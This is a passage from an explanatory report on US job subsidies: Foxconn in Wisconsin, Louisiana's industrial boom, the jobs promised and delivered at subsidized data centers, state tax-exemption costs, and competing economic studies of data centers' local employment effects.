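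Foxconn has done better on its smaller promise. WEDC (2025), a release from the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation, which runs the program, reports that by the end of 2024 Foxconn had created 1,242 jobs and earned $62.9 million in credits, or about $51,000 per job. These figures are more reliable than those for most deals because the agency checks them, and the Wisconsin Legislature had its own auditors review that checking every year for five years.

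The same release announced 1,374 more jobs by 2029 in return for another $16 million. The 2021 contract already required 212 of those as part of its target of 1,454 jobs by the end of 2025, so the new promise adds 1,162. *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* (Schulz, 2026) reported in September that the company had more than 1,000 employees in the county, said it was making AI servers, and expected to add about 700 people by mid-2027. If Foxconn reaches its 2029 target, it will have a fifth of the jobs it first promised.

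Microsoft has built a data center in Mount Pleasant on land the village assembled for Foxconn. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported that about 10,000 construction workers worked on the project and that about 550 people now work there full time. Lehr's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026) reported that Microsoft expects that number to reach 800 after a second building opens by 2028. Together, the two companies have about 1,800 permanent jobs, or 14 percent of Foxconn's original promise. These jobs are some return on the roads, land and power lines prepared for a factory that never came, but it is hard to credit the Foxconn deal with attracting Microsoft, which might have chosen another site nearby. In September 2026, the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center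 Incentive* announced that Microsoft had also given up a local incentive worth up to $5 million a year.

### Optimism and deliberate misstatement

Large projects fall short of their promised benefits so often that researchers have asked whether forecasters are mistaken or dishonest. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of megaprojects, distinguishes optimism bias, in which planners honestly expect too much, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval.

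In their 2002 paper *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and that errors would shrink as planners learned, so deliberate misstatement was the better explanation.

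Frequent overruns don't prove that planners were dishonest. Governments choose among many proposals and tend to approve those whose estimates happened to be too favorable. Overruns would therefore be common even if every planner were honest, for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to overpay.

Flyvbjerg's data cover costs and use, such as how many passengers ride a new railway, and he doesn't show that job promises fail in the same way. Companies' promises may be more accurate, because a company that earns tax credits by hiring loses them if it falls short, whereas a planner seldom pays for a cost overrun. Promised jobs also match industry gains in Slattery and Zidar's data, which suggests that companies don't generally exaggerate by much. Officials' forecasts for the wider economy seem more like the railway forecasts, since nobody loses money when they are wrong.

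Foxconn may have inflated its jobs promise, or it may have made a sincere forecast that proved wrong. It had good reason to name a large number while states were bidding, and its credits cost it nothing if it missed the target. But it blamed market conditions that had changed since 2017, and it could plausibly have abandoned a product because it couldn't sell it at a profit. An outsider would need the company's internal plans from 2017 to tell which explanation is right.

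### Louisiana's industrial boom

Louisiana is a test of whether many megaprojects together raise employment. In 2014 The Data Center, a New Orleans research group, described tens of billions of dollars of expected investment in refineries, chemical plants and liquefied natural gas export terminals, with thousands of jobs promised. The group's follow-up report, *Pathways to Prosperity* (Plyer and Hyde, 2026), found that $90 billion of investment arrived, along with billions in tax subsidies. Yet employment in Louisiana grew by 0.18 percent from 2015 to 2025, compared with 10.4 percent nationally, and the state's population fell by 52,000.

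The investment may still have created jobs that were offset by losses elsewhere in the state's economy. In *A close look at data on oil and gas employment in Louisiana*, Habans and Kolker (2026) trace the industry's decline to late 2014, when the price of oil fell. Drilling moved from the Gulf to cheaper shale fields, mostly in Texas. Louisiana's oil and gas extraction jobs fell from about 50,000 in the early 2010s to 27,000 in 2024.

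That loss explains only part of the gap. Louisiana has about 1.6 million private jobs, so growth at the national rate would have added roughly 160,000. Extraction lost about 23,000. Habans and Kolker list multipliers of about 2.1 for drilling and its support services, which would bring the total loss to about 48,000, though they warn that multipliers tend to run high. Even the larger figure leaves more than two-thirds of the gap unexplained. The "thousands" of jobs the boom's backers hoped for would have been too few to close the gap, even if all of them had appeared.

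Much of the employment in Louisiana's boom was temporary construction work. Nonresidential construction employment grew by 17 percent between 2007 and 2018, mostly after 2014, while all other employment in the state fell slightly. In 2017, the coastal parish (county) of Cameron had five times as many construction workers as it had total workers in the 2000s. Jobs running the plants grew slowly, partly because automation has reduced the number of operators needed per dollar of investment.

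A rough calculation shows how few jobs the $90 billion created. Refineries and chemical plants employed 39,000 people statewide in 2024, many of them in plants much older than the boom. Even if all those jobs had been new, the investment would have come to $2.3 million per job, more than four times the investment per promised job in Hyundai's original plan for Alabama. The figure is inexact because the money also built gas terminals, whose workers may fall under another category in official statistics.

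A boom can lift a local economy, as it did in Lake Charles, near several of the largest projects. Employment there rose 14 percent between 2014 and 2019, compared with 9 percent nationally and less than half a percent in Louisiana. Industrial construction drove the rise, and construction employment in the surrounding parish tapered off after 2020.

State employment totals can't show whether any particular plant delivered the promised jobs, though, and some plants may have met every target in their contracts. The totals do show that $90 billion of capital-intensive investment was not enough to make up for weakness elsewhere. Louisiana now expects another $100 billion of investment in gas terminals, a steel mill and AI data centers.

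### Famous failures and ordinary deals

Foxconn is likely the subsidy deal Americans know best, which probably makes such deals look worse than they are. Reporters write little about a plant that opens on time and hires the promised number of workers, but they can cover an empty site for years. Few people outside Alabama know that Hyundai hired more workers there than it promised.

Differences in deal size make the problem worse. Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs, nearly nine times as many as the average deal. Suppose a state's program consisted of Foxconn and 99 average deals, and all 99 delivered in full. Ninety-nine percent of the deals would have succeeded, but with Foxconn at 1,242 jobs, the program would have delivered about 93 percent of the promised jobs. Someone who knew only the Foxconn story would guess far lower than either figure.

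Systematic studies also have a selection problem, which may make the deals look more successful than they were. Slattery and Zidar could use only deals that the press or watchdog groups reported, and their comparison required a known runner-up. They note that some firms may name an implausible runner-up to push up the bidding. Such a place may have been growing more slowly than the winner anyway, which would exaggerate the winner's gain. The deals in the comparison also date from 2002 to 2012, before most of the very large subsidies for chip plants and data centers. Results from car plants and offices may be a poor guide to projects that need far more capital per worker.

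## What do public records show about jobs at subsidized data centers?

Data center operators usually promise few permanent jobs. Tech Brew's *The data center pitch vs. the numbers* reports that the minimum states require ranges from 5 to 100 jobs per project. Some operators have created more jobs than they promised, while others have missed even these small targets. Some states don't let the public see the job counts.

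### Why a finished data center needs few workers

Software does most of the work in a data center. It assigns computing tasks to servers, tracks temperature and power use, and moves work off machines that fail. Engineers can supervise much of this from another city. The people on site mostly look after the hardware and the building. Virginia's audit commission, JLARC, lists facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance workers, along with contractors such as electricians, pipefitters and security guards who work there full time. Each building has hundreds of electrical and mechanical parts that wear out, and crews may need to rearrange the power and cooling when new servers arrive.

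JLARC's typical data center has 250,000 square feet and about 50 workers, or one worker for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centers have one for every 650 square feet, so a warehouse of the same size might employ about 385 people. The data center costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, or $5 million to $6.5 million per worker. That is at least ten times what Hyundai planned to invest per job in Alabama, before adjusting for inflation. The data center jobs pay well, averaging about $100,000 a year across employees and contractors.

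In fiscal 2025, operators in Virginia's exemption program invested $48.6 billion and added 1,610 jobs, or about $30 million per added job. Some of that money probably replaced old servers or paid for buildings that had not opened yet, so the typical investment per new job is lower.

### Promised and delivered jobs

For a few projects, reporters or officials have published both the number of jobs promised and a later count. The subsidies in the table cover different lengths of time, so their costs per job aren't comparable.

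| Project | Subsidy | Promised permanent jobs | Latest count | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Michigan | About $1 million a year | 1,000 | 26 | 2022 |
| Microsoft, Washington State | $68.4 million in 2023 | No public figure for the company | 417 | July 2024 |
| JPMorgan Chase, New York, first data center | $36.7 million, 2017–2024 | 5 | 25 | 2024 |
| JPMorgan Chase, New York, expansion | Up to $76.7 million | 1 | Under construction | April 2026 |
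| Microsoft, Illinois, three sites | $57.2 million (estimate) | 60 | About 200 at all its operating Illinois data centers | 2025 |

Switch, a Nevada data center company, fell furthest short of its job promises. In 2015 it promised to create 1,000 jobs and invest $5 billion in a former furniture company building near Grand Rapids. *Data centers create few jobs* (House, 2024) reported that it had created only 26 by a 2022 deadline. *Michigan Offers Handouts for Data Centers Promising Jobs. Will Those Jobs Come?* (Kim and Anwar, 2025) reported that Michigan's law had made the tax exemption depend on 400 jobs by 2022 and 1,000 by 2026. But Michigan changed the deal's definition of a job, and Switch kept saving an estimated $1 million a year, or about $38,000 for each of the 26 jobs, which is roughly the median wage at the site. Switch has since begun an expansion and says it still intends to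 meet its long-term goals.

Washington State's 2010 data center law required each center to create at least 35 permanent jobs. A month later, lawmakers lowered the requirement to three jobs per 20,000 square feet where that was fewer than 35, and let operators count security and maintenance contractors. A center of 100,000 square feet then had to create only 15 jobs.

The Seattle Times and ProPublica found that nobody outside the government could check the job counts at individual Washington data centers, because state law keeps them confidential. The state revenue department attributed 108,320 jobs in 2022 to the 22 companies that used the tax exemption, but it had counted everyone those companies employed in the state, including all 70,379 Microsoft employees. Microsoft told the reporters that 417 people worked in its Washington data centers.

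The best-known case is a JPMorgan Chase data center in Orangeburg, a suburb of New York City. Kinniburgh (2026), in *This Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break*, reported that the bank won a $77 million subsidy in 2024 for an expansion that would create one job. The subsidy exempts up to $916 million of equipment and materials from sales tax. Nobody attended the public hearing, and an official closed it after 20 minutes of silence. Reinvent Albany's *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job* calls the subsidy the largest per job ever recorded in the United States.

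The bank promised to add one job at a site that already had staff. It had promised five jobs at its first data center there and later reported 25. If the expansion also hires more people than promised, the cost per job will fall sharply, but even with 25 hires, each job would cost about $3 million. Steven Porath, who runs the county agency that approved the deal, said the project would also bring more than 1,400 temporary construction jobs and regular upgrade work for union electricians. His agency has a financial interest in such deals, since Reinvent Albany calculates that the agency will collect about $2.3 million in commission on this one.

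Microsoft's Illinois data centers are a common example of a bad deal, but critics often mistake promised jobs for jobs created. Tech Brew, citing CNBC, wrote that one of them got a tax break of more than $38 million and created just 20 permanent jobs. Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry* for the site, in the Chicago suburb of Northlake, describes those jobs as projected. Illinois law requires at least 20 jobs per project, and 29 of the 34 projects in the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report* list exactly 20, whereas actual headcounts would vary much more.

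The $38 million is also uncertain. It is exactly 10 percent of Microsoft's promised investment at Northlake, while the state now estimates the benefit at 6.25 percent, or $24.3 million. The lower rate matches the state sales tax, and the higher one may include local sales taxes, which the exemption also covers. Neither estimate includes the servers that Microsoft will buy later to replace the first ones. Microsoft's own figure of about 200 workers suggests that it has more than met its promise of 60 jobs at its three sites. However, the 200 may include people at other buildings, because Microsoft (2025) covers all the company's operating data centers in the state.

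Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana and the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, are among the largest AI projects, but they are too new for a fair comparison. Older sites give a rough idea of what to expect. Kim and Anwar cite reporting by Business Insider and The Wall Street Journal that even the largest data centers in Ohio and Texas hire fewer than 150 permanent employees.

Texas gives operators five years to meet their job and investment targets, so the state has checked few of the recent projects. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that the state had audited 20 of the 138 data centers in its exemption program and found six in breach. At least four of the six had not created the required jobs, although Texas requires only 20 jobs at a smaller center and 40 at a larger one. The 20 audited centers probably aren't typical, because older projects reach the deadline first.

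### The cost per job

Good Jobs First, which campaigns against such subsidies, has found that data center tax breaks cost as much as $2 million per job, according to Kim and Anwar. Its entry for Northlake works out to $1.94 million per promised job, or $1.2 million using the state's lower estimate of the subsidy. Across all 34 Illinois projects, the cost is about $912,000 per promised job.

These calculations count promised jobs as actual hires. Estimates for a single project can differ widely. Reinvent Albany, which also opposes these subsidies, estimates the subsidy for a proposed data center in Genesee County, New York, at $6.4 million per job, while the news site Investigative Post puts it at more than $11 million.

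Dividing one year's tax savings by the number of people employed that year avoids some of these problems. Microsoft saved about $164,000 per data center worker in Washington. In Virginia, the operators using the exemption saved $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, or about $207,000 for each of their 9,395 workers. Their new jobs paid nearly $120,000 on average, so the public gave up more tax revenue per worker than the average new worker earned.

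State auditors in Washington calculated a similar figure in 2017, about $205,000 per job. They seem to have divided a projected annual cost of $53.3 million by 260, the minimum number of jobs that the companies then using the exemption had to create to qualify. The figure is therefore the yearly cost per required job, and the cost per actual job may have been lower.

Porath calls cost per job an outdated way to judge a data center because it leaves out construction and other economic benefits. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to raise tax revenue. But New York created agencies like his to expand job opportunities, and his agency's mission statement makes that its top priority, so it should expect people to ask how many jobs it gets for the money.

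### State totals

Virginia has the most detailed records. Since 2022 it has required every company that uses its exemption to report jobs and investment each year. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation, operators reported a total of 7,955 jobs in fiscal 2024 and 9,395 in fiscal 2025. No agency checked these figures.

Other estimates for Virginia are much larger.

| Source | Period | Total jobs, including indirect and induced |
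|---|---|---|
| Virginia Department of Taxation | Fiscal 2025 | 31,502 |
| JLARC | Yearly average, fiscal 2021–2023 | 74,000 |
| NVTC, an industry group | 2025 | More than 112,000 |
| PwC, for a trade group | 2024 | 169,560 |

The studies define the industry and its effects differently. JLARC's total includes 59,000 construction jobs. The Department of Taxation counts the people who work at participating data centers, plus about 22,000 other jobs that the centers' operations and investment support.

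PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) has the highest total mainly because it starts with 49,000 direct jobs in Virginia, about six times the number that operators reported to the state for fiscal 2024. Construction doesn't seem to explain the gap, because PwC counts the effects of capital spending separately. PwC may have counted a broader industry, including office workers at data processing and web hosting firms.

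These larger totals come from groups with a stake in the debate. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for the large technology companies, commissioned PwC's work and cited its estimate of more than 103,000 direct jobs in Texas when legislators there considered repealing the exemption. The Northern Virginia Technology Council published its own study (NVTC 2026). The state's figures also come from an interested party, the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, which recruits companies to the state. It collected the reports and built the model behind the 22,000 additional jobs.

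JLARC has no such stake, and its findings support both sides. It estimated that the exemption adds 84 jobs for every $1 million of cost, compared with 58 for the average Virginia incentive. That is about $12,000 per job, compared with $207,000 a year for each person working at the data centers. The lower figure includes construction and supplier jobs, and JLARC assumed that 90 percent or more of the investment depended on the exemption. At the 30 percent that researchers estimated for Georgia, the same $1 million would add about 28 jobs. In a later review, JLARC found that data centers receive most of the state's incentive money but support few long-term jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

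### Why the cost outran the forecasts

In 2010, Virginia expected its exemption to cost about $2.1 million a year. When lawmakers renewed it in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group that argues for spending the money on public services. By fiscal 2025 the cost was $1.9 billion. Part of the increase came from better records, because the state had been underestimating the cost, and JLARC's estimates rose when companies had to start reporting their exempt purchases.

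In May 2025, Georgia expected to waive about $327 million in the coming fiscal year under two sales tax exemptions for data centers and computer equipment. That forecast proved too low within months, and the state has since raised it to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). This error was separate from the one that had inflated Georgia's job figures.

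Texas lawmakers who created the state's data center tax exemption in 2013 expected it to cost at most $14 million over the next two-year budget, according to Gainey's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (2026). In 2023, officials forecast that it would cost about $130 million in 2025. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Tax Exemptions & Tax Incidence* (2025) put the 2025 cost at $1.016 billion.

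The new Texas forecast is probably too low as well. In it, the cost stays at about $1.6 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. But by July 2026 the state had approved 59 more data centers for the exemption that year and expected to approve about ten more each month. The state's chief revenue estimator told senators that the next estimate would be "significantly higher."

The cost of these exemptions was hard to forecast because few people in 2013 expected companies to spend so much on AI servers, and because the exemptions generally have no annual limit. Texas also doesn't make businesses itemize their exempt purchases, so its estimators rely partly on outside data. The job requirements don't rise with the spending. A large Texas center must create 40 jobs, and if it buys $500 million of equipment, it saves about $31 million in state sales tax, or $780,000 per required job. If it buys $5 billion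 of equipment, it saves about $313 million, or $7.8 million per job.

### Lost sales tax and new property tax

The best fiscal argument for data centers is that they bring in property tax while using few public services. They have few employees, so they add little traffic and few children to local schools. An executive at Equinix, a data center company, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the sales tax exemption was "effectively a tax sourcing question," because it moves revenue from state sales tax to local property tax.

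Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, has gained the most from this exchange. Data centers supplied 31 percent of its local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC, and the county has used the money to lower real estate tax rates and build its reserves. *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout advocating for data centers, puts their 2024 property tax payments to the county at $733 million.

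Some smaller places depend on data centers to a similar degree. Data centers make up more than a quarter of the tax base in Grant County, Washington, where the farming town of Quincy has built an $80 million high school. In Illinois, three data centers made up about 28 percent of Northlake's tax base last year, according to the Daily Herald.

How much tax revenue a county gains from a data center depends largely on its own tax rates. JLARC calculated that $150 million of computer equipment would bring in $10.8 million over five years in one Virginia county and only $0.4 million in another. Counties that compete for data centers by lowering those rates give up much of that revenue. Local officials may also undervalue the buildings, as critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of doing.

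State governments usually do worse. JLARC estimated that Virginia gets back 48 cents in state revenue for every dollar of state tax it gives up through the exemption, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive.

The Department of Taxation's report seems to contradict this, finding that every dollar of exemption brings in $1.70. The main difference is that it combines state and local revenue, and about two-thirds of the $5.3 billion it expects over five years goes to local governments. The exemption costs $3.2 billion, and the state bears roughly three-quarters of that, judging by JLARC's figures for fiscal 2023. The state would lose about $2.4 billion and collect $1.7 billion, or 72 cents for each dollar it gives up. The report also credits the exemption with all the revenue, even from data centers that would have come to the state without it.

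County officials may want a data center that adds few jobs partly because the county receives most of the new revenue, while taxpayers across the state bear most of the cost. A state could in principle share the gains, but none of the local money automatically replaces what the state has lost.

Industry groups warn that repeal would drive investment away and shrink local revenue. Nathan Jensen, the political scientist who studied the Kansas City contest, told Cobler that a state could lose half the investment and still come out ahead by taxing the rest in full. For example, if operators bought $10 billion of equipment a year under a 6 percent sales tax, the exemption would cost the state $600 million. If repeal halved their purchases, the state would collect $300 million instead of nothing. This is a good argument for repeal from the state's perspective, but a county like Loudoun could lose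 a large part of its future property tax.

Virginia has added a tax on the electricity data centers use, while companies keep building there. The state's 2026 budget sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, according to George Mason University (2026). A data center that drew 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million, regardless of how many people it employed.

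## Do data centers raise employment in the places that host them?

Counting a data center's workers misses most of the ways the project could change local employment. Suppliers may hire, restaurants may get busier, and other employers may lose electricians to the new site. To measure the net effect, economists compare employment in places with and without data centers. Several teams published estimates in 2026, ranging from no detectable gain to several thousand jobs for a typical host county.

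### Finding a fair comparison

Developers shortlist places for their power, land and fiber-optic lines, and these places tend to be growing already. In *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, a magazine adaptation of their research, Bahar and Wright estimated that simply comparing host counties with others would overstate the job gain by a factor of three.

Suppose a county with 100,000 jobs gets a data center and has 112,000 jobs ten years later, while the average county without one grows from 100,000 to 106,000. Simply comparing the two suggests that the data center added 6,000 jobs. But if the host county had already been growing half a percentage point faster each year, about 5,000 of those jobs would probably have come anyway.

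The most common remedy is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much employment changed in host counties after a data center opened, then subtract the change over the same years in counties without one. This removes lasting differences between counties, such as size. The method works only if employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the data center, so researchers check whether it did before the opening. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) uses it to study counties across the country before and after their first data center opened. Hicks used it in his preliminary estimates for the 254 counties of Texas from 2000 to 2024, counting each new data center. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version, published in November.

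Researchers can also choose better places to compare. Bahar and Wright now compare places that got data centers with the sites of 52 projects that developers announced and then canceled. This resembles comparing winning and runner-up counties for car plants, since developers had judged both the built and the canceled sites suitable. But developers don't cancel at random. If some pulled out because the local economy was weakening or the grid couldn't supply the power, those places would have grown more slowly anyway, and the comparison would exaggerate the gain from a data center.

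The remaining approach is an instrument, something that makes data centers more likely in some counties but affects employment there in no other way. Researchers then use only the part of data center growth that the instrument predicts:

Effect of data centers = difference in employment linked to the instrument ÷ difference in data center growth linked to the instrument

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, built two instruments for about 3,130 counties. One multiplies a county's closeness to long-distance fiber lines by the growth of data center revenue in China. The other multiplies its share of America's urban college population in 1980 by revenue growth in the rest of the world. Growth abroad reflects worldwide demand for computing and has little to do with events in any one American county.

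These instruments predict data center growth very strongly, but that doesn't show that they affect employment only through data centers. Counties with many college graduates in 1980 had good prospects for many other reasons, such as software firms and hospitals. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both historical measures with measures based on terrain where fiber routes were cheap to build and on points where a data center can connect to a line. They report that the new instrument doesn't systematically predict how counties were doing before the data center boom, which is an improvement. The revised estimates still show gains in total and construction employment.

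Bahar and Wright's own instrument combined a county's electrical substations with the national growth of data centers. Tests on industries that data centers shouldn't affect suggested that it was picking up other causes of growth, so they used it only to check whether the effect was positive.

### Jobs in the data center's own industry

Bahar and Wright's revised results cover about 1,500 facilities, with employment and wage data from 2003 to 2024. In local labor markets that received their first large data center, employment rose 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications over the first decade of operation. These industries are small, so the increases come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county.

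Hicks estimated 153 additional data processing jobs for each data center in Texas, which is in the middle of that range. But his estimate was so uncertain that he treated it as zero. He also found no net gain in the wider information sector, which includes data processing, telecommunications, publishing and broadcasting. He concluded that losses in other parts of the sector offset the new data center jobs.

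Some of those jobs may not have been new. Hicks points out that since 2010, employment at wired telecommunications carriers has fallen by 294,000 nationally, while data processing has gained 256,000. Some of the same people may be doing similar work for the same companies under a different industry code. This is plausible for the country as a whole, but it fits badly with Bahar and Wright's finding that telecommunications jobs also rose in host areas, since relabeling would have reduced them.

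The two teams therefore have fairly similar estimates of the number of jobs, but they disagree about whether to believe them. With data from one state, Hicks could easily have missed a gain of 150 jobs, so his result is weak evidence that the true number is zero. It is much better evidence against a gain of several thousand.

In Bahar and Wright's revised results, telecommunications jobs rise around hyperscale centers but not around colocation centers. They reason that a hyperscale campus needs high-capacity fiber and network operations centers nearby, while a colocation center's tenants may have no staff in the area. But in their May note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright 2026), they had found similar gains around both types, 46 percent for hyperscale and 36 percent for colocation. The overall telecommunications gain barely changed between the two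 versions, so it seems more solid than the difference between types.

Local officials often hope that a data center will attract other technology firms. The May note reported such a cluster around hyperscale centers, mostly web search and internet publishing companies. But the estimated gain in those industries was 123 percent in data up to 2016, compared with a 61 percent loss among the eleven counties whose first center opened later. Hicks and colleagues found that neither large nor small data centers anchored technology clusters in Texas. They suggest this is because AI training can run far from the people who use the results.

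### Total employment

The biggest disagreement is about jobs outside the data center's own industry. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, May 2026), a working paper with the same title as the Texas article, reported that a first large data center raised total private employment by 4 to 5 percent within six years. That was about 4,400 jobs in the median county, including 700 in construction. The paper covered about 770 facilities and 93 host counties, and compared each host with a synthetic county, the method Wu and Liu used for Arizona's chip plants.

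The paper's revised results put the gain at 100 to 200 jobs, replacing an earlier figure of 4,400. The earlier figure was large for facilities that, according to the paper, typically employ 50 to 200 people each, though about half of the counties went on to attract more data centers, which would explain part of the gain.

Brookings, which published the revision, attributes the change to a larger sample, but the change in comparison group probably mattered more. The May estimate compared host counties with counties that had never had a large data center. A synthetic county can match a host county's past growth, but not whatever made developers expect the host to do well. Bahar and Wright then used places with canceled projects, which had also attracted developers, and the estimate fell sharply. This suggests that most of the 4,400 jobs would have come without the data centers.

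Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are general donors to Brookings, which says their donations did not influence the findings. The revision at least went against the donors' interest, since it lowered the estimated job gains and described state incentives as possibly poorly targeted.

Yue and Zeng found gains close to Bahar and Wright's earlier ones. Employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years after a county's first data center opened and by roughly 3.5 percent in the longer run. The gain was about 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones. According to *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a summary from Yue's university, Georgia Tech, cities already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that data centers use, while rural counties bring many of them in from outside. The summary also mentions a small drop in rural unemployment.

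That explanation is reasonable, but faster growth in the chosen counties could produce the same pattern. A county that grew 0.3 percentage points a year faster than its comparison group would be 0.9 percent ahead after three years and about 3.5 percent ahead after twelve. Metropolitan counties are also the most likely to have other sources of growth when a data center arrives. Yue and Zeng compared hosts with similar counties, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

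Alvarez and colleagues measured growth in data center revenue instead of the arrival of a first center. In the May version of their paper, multiplying cumulative data center revenue by about 2.7 in a county that already had centers raised total employment between 1995 and 2020 by 3.9 percent. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent and could have been due to chance.

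These effects are implausibly large. Counties with data centers gained about 2.5 units on average, so 3.9 percent per unit implies almost 10 percent more jobs. A simpler calculation, which records only whether a county ever had a data center, gives 17.5 percent. In a county of 100,000 jobs, that would be 17,500 extra jobs from an industry that employs a few hundred people there. Because of the instruments used, the estimates in the May version probably include some of the general growth of educated cities.

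Other evidence suggests that spending at data centers doesn't spread far. *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) describes an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023. The study found about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt of capacity after three to five years, or about 274 for a 100-megawatt center. Most were in transportation, warehousing, and professional and technical services. Employment changed little in shops and restaurants, where forecasters expect many of the induced jobs.

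Bahar and Wright also studied satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity. Wright says in Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* that a data center appears as a bright dot that doesn't spread, whereas the community around a large factory lights up over time.

### Construction

Hicks's clearest result was in construction, where each new data center in Texas added about 195 jobs in nonresidential building. Before the data centers arrived, employment in that industry had followed the same trend in host counties as in other counties. Using a second method, which tracked employment quarter by quarter around each opening, Hicks found no statistically significant gain. The journal version reports a short-term increase in construction and no lasting gains.

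The other studies also mostly find that the construction gain fades. In the May version of the paper by Alvarez and colleagues, the estimated effect per unit of data center growth fell from 0.60 in 2005 to 0.07 (about 7 percent) in 2020. Within states, the 2020 effect was close to zero. Yue and Zeng found that building permits rose by 16 percent, though permits measure planned building, not employment.

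Hicks also found larger employment effects in Texas counties that got their data centers early than in those that got them later. He suggests this may be because the later centers had less time to affect employment before the data ended, or because companies had learned to install equipment with fewer workers.

### Wages, home prices and electricity

Bahar and Wright's May paper reported that wages rose by about 3 percent, but their revised results show no change. Alvarez and colleagues found that total wages on tax returns rose by 5.9 percent per unit of data center growth by 2020, but the number of returns rose by the same percentage. The average wage per return therefore barely changed, which suggests that total wages rose mostly because the counties gained people. Yue and Zeng report a 5 percent rise in wages. If that is total pay in the county, most of it comes from the 3.5 percent rise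 in employment they also found, and pay per job rose by only about 1.4 percent.

Home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent in Bahar and Wright's revised results. Alvarez and colleagues' estimate per unit of growth works out to about 8 percent by 2020, and they still found a somewhat smaller effect when they compared counties within states. If home prices rise and wages don't, homeowners gain while renters and first-time buyers are worse off.

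Yue and Zeng estimate that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened. They could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they consider it less certain than their other results. Alvarez and colleagues' estimate is 0.009, which seems to be in dollars per kilowatt-hour. That would be an increase of 0.9 cents, or perhaps 8 percent of the price. If the estimate were on the same scale as their job figures, it would mean 0.9 percent, but the average county's electricity price would then have risen by only 3.8 percent between 1995 and 2020, when American prices actually rose by about half.

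The effect on electricity prices disappeared when Alvarez and colleagues compared counties within the same state. Data centers may still raise prices, though. States regulate utilities, and a utility can spread the cost of new power lines over customers in many counties, so prices may also rise in neighboring counties without a data center.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What changed | Compared with | Estimated jobs |
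|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks and colleagues | New data centers in Texas | Texas counties without them | No lasting gain detected |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | First large data center | Places with canceled projects | About 100–200 in a typical county |
| Bahar and Wright, May draft | First large data center | Counties that never had one | 4–5 percent more private jobs |
| Yue and Zeng | First data center | Similar counties without one | About 3.5 percent more jobs |
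| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Growth in data center revenue | Counties with different fiber access and education | 3.9 percent more jobs per unit of growth |

Bahar and Wright's revised estimate covers the industries closest to data centers, while Yue and Zeng counted employment in every industry. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a gain of 200 jobs would be only 0.2 percent, too small to detect in a study of total employment. Yue and Zeng's 3.5 percent would be 3,500 jobs in the same county, so most of the claimed gain must come from effects on other businesses, which are the hardest to separate from ordinary growth.

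The two studies also cover different amounts of building. Yue and Zeng measure effects from the opening of the first data center, and they found larger gains where several more followed within five years. Alvarez and colleagues add up 25 years of revenue, so their estimates combine the effects of the first center and all later ones. They think this partly explains why their results differ from Yue and Zeng's.

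County size explains some of the rest, because a national average can combine a large gain in cities with almost none in rural areas. But county size doesn't explain why Hicks found so little, since many Texas data centers are in and around the state's big cities. Either Texas is unusual or, more likely, some of the gain that Yue and Zeng found in metropolitan counties has causes other than data centers.

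The best-supported conclusions are that data centers add at most a few hundred jobs in their own and closely related industries, that construction work rises and then fades, and that pay per worker hardly changes. Estimates of larger gains in total employment depend heavily on the choice of comparison counties, and Bahar and Wright's estimate fell sharply when they chose a better group. I would put little weight on these estimates until another team confirms them using canceled projects or a similar comparison.

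These estimates also measure a data center's effect on its county, whether or not a subsidy brought it there. Researchers estimated that 30 percent of data center activity in Georgia would not have happened without the subsidy. At that rate, the subsidy would account for 60 of the 200 jobs per host county.

### The largest AI campuses

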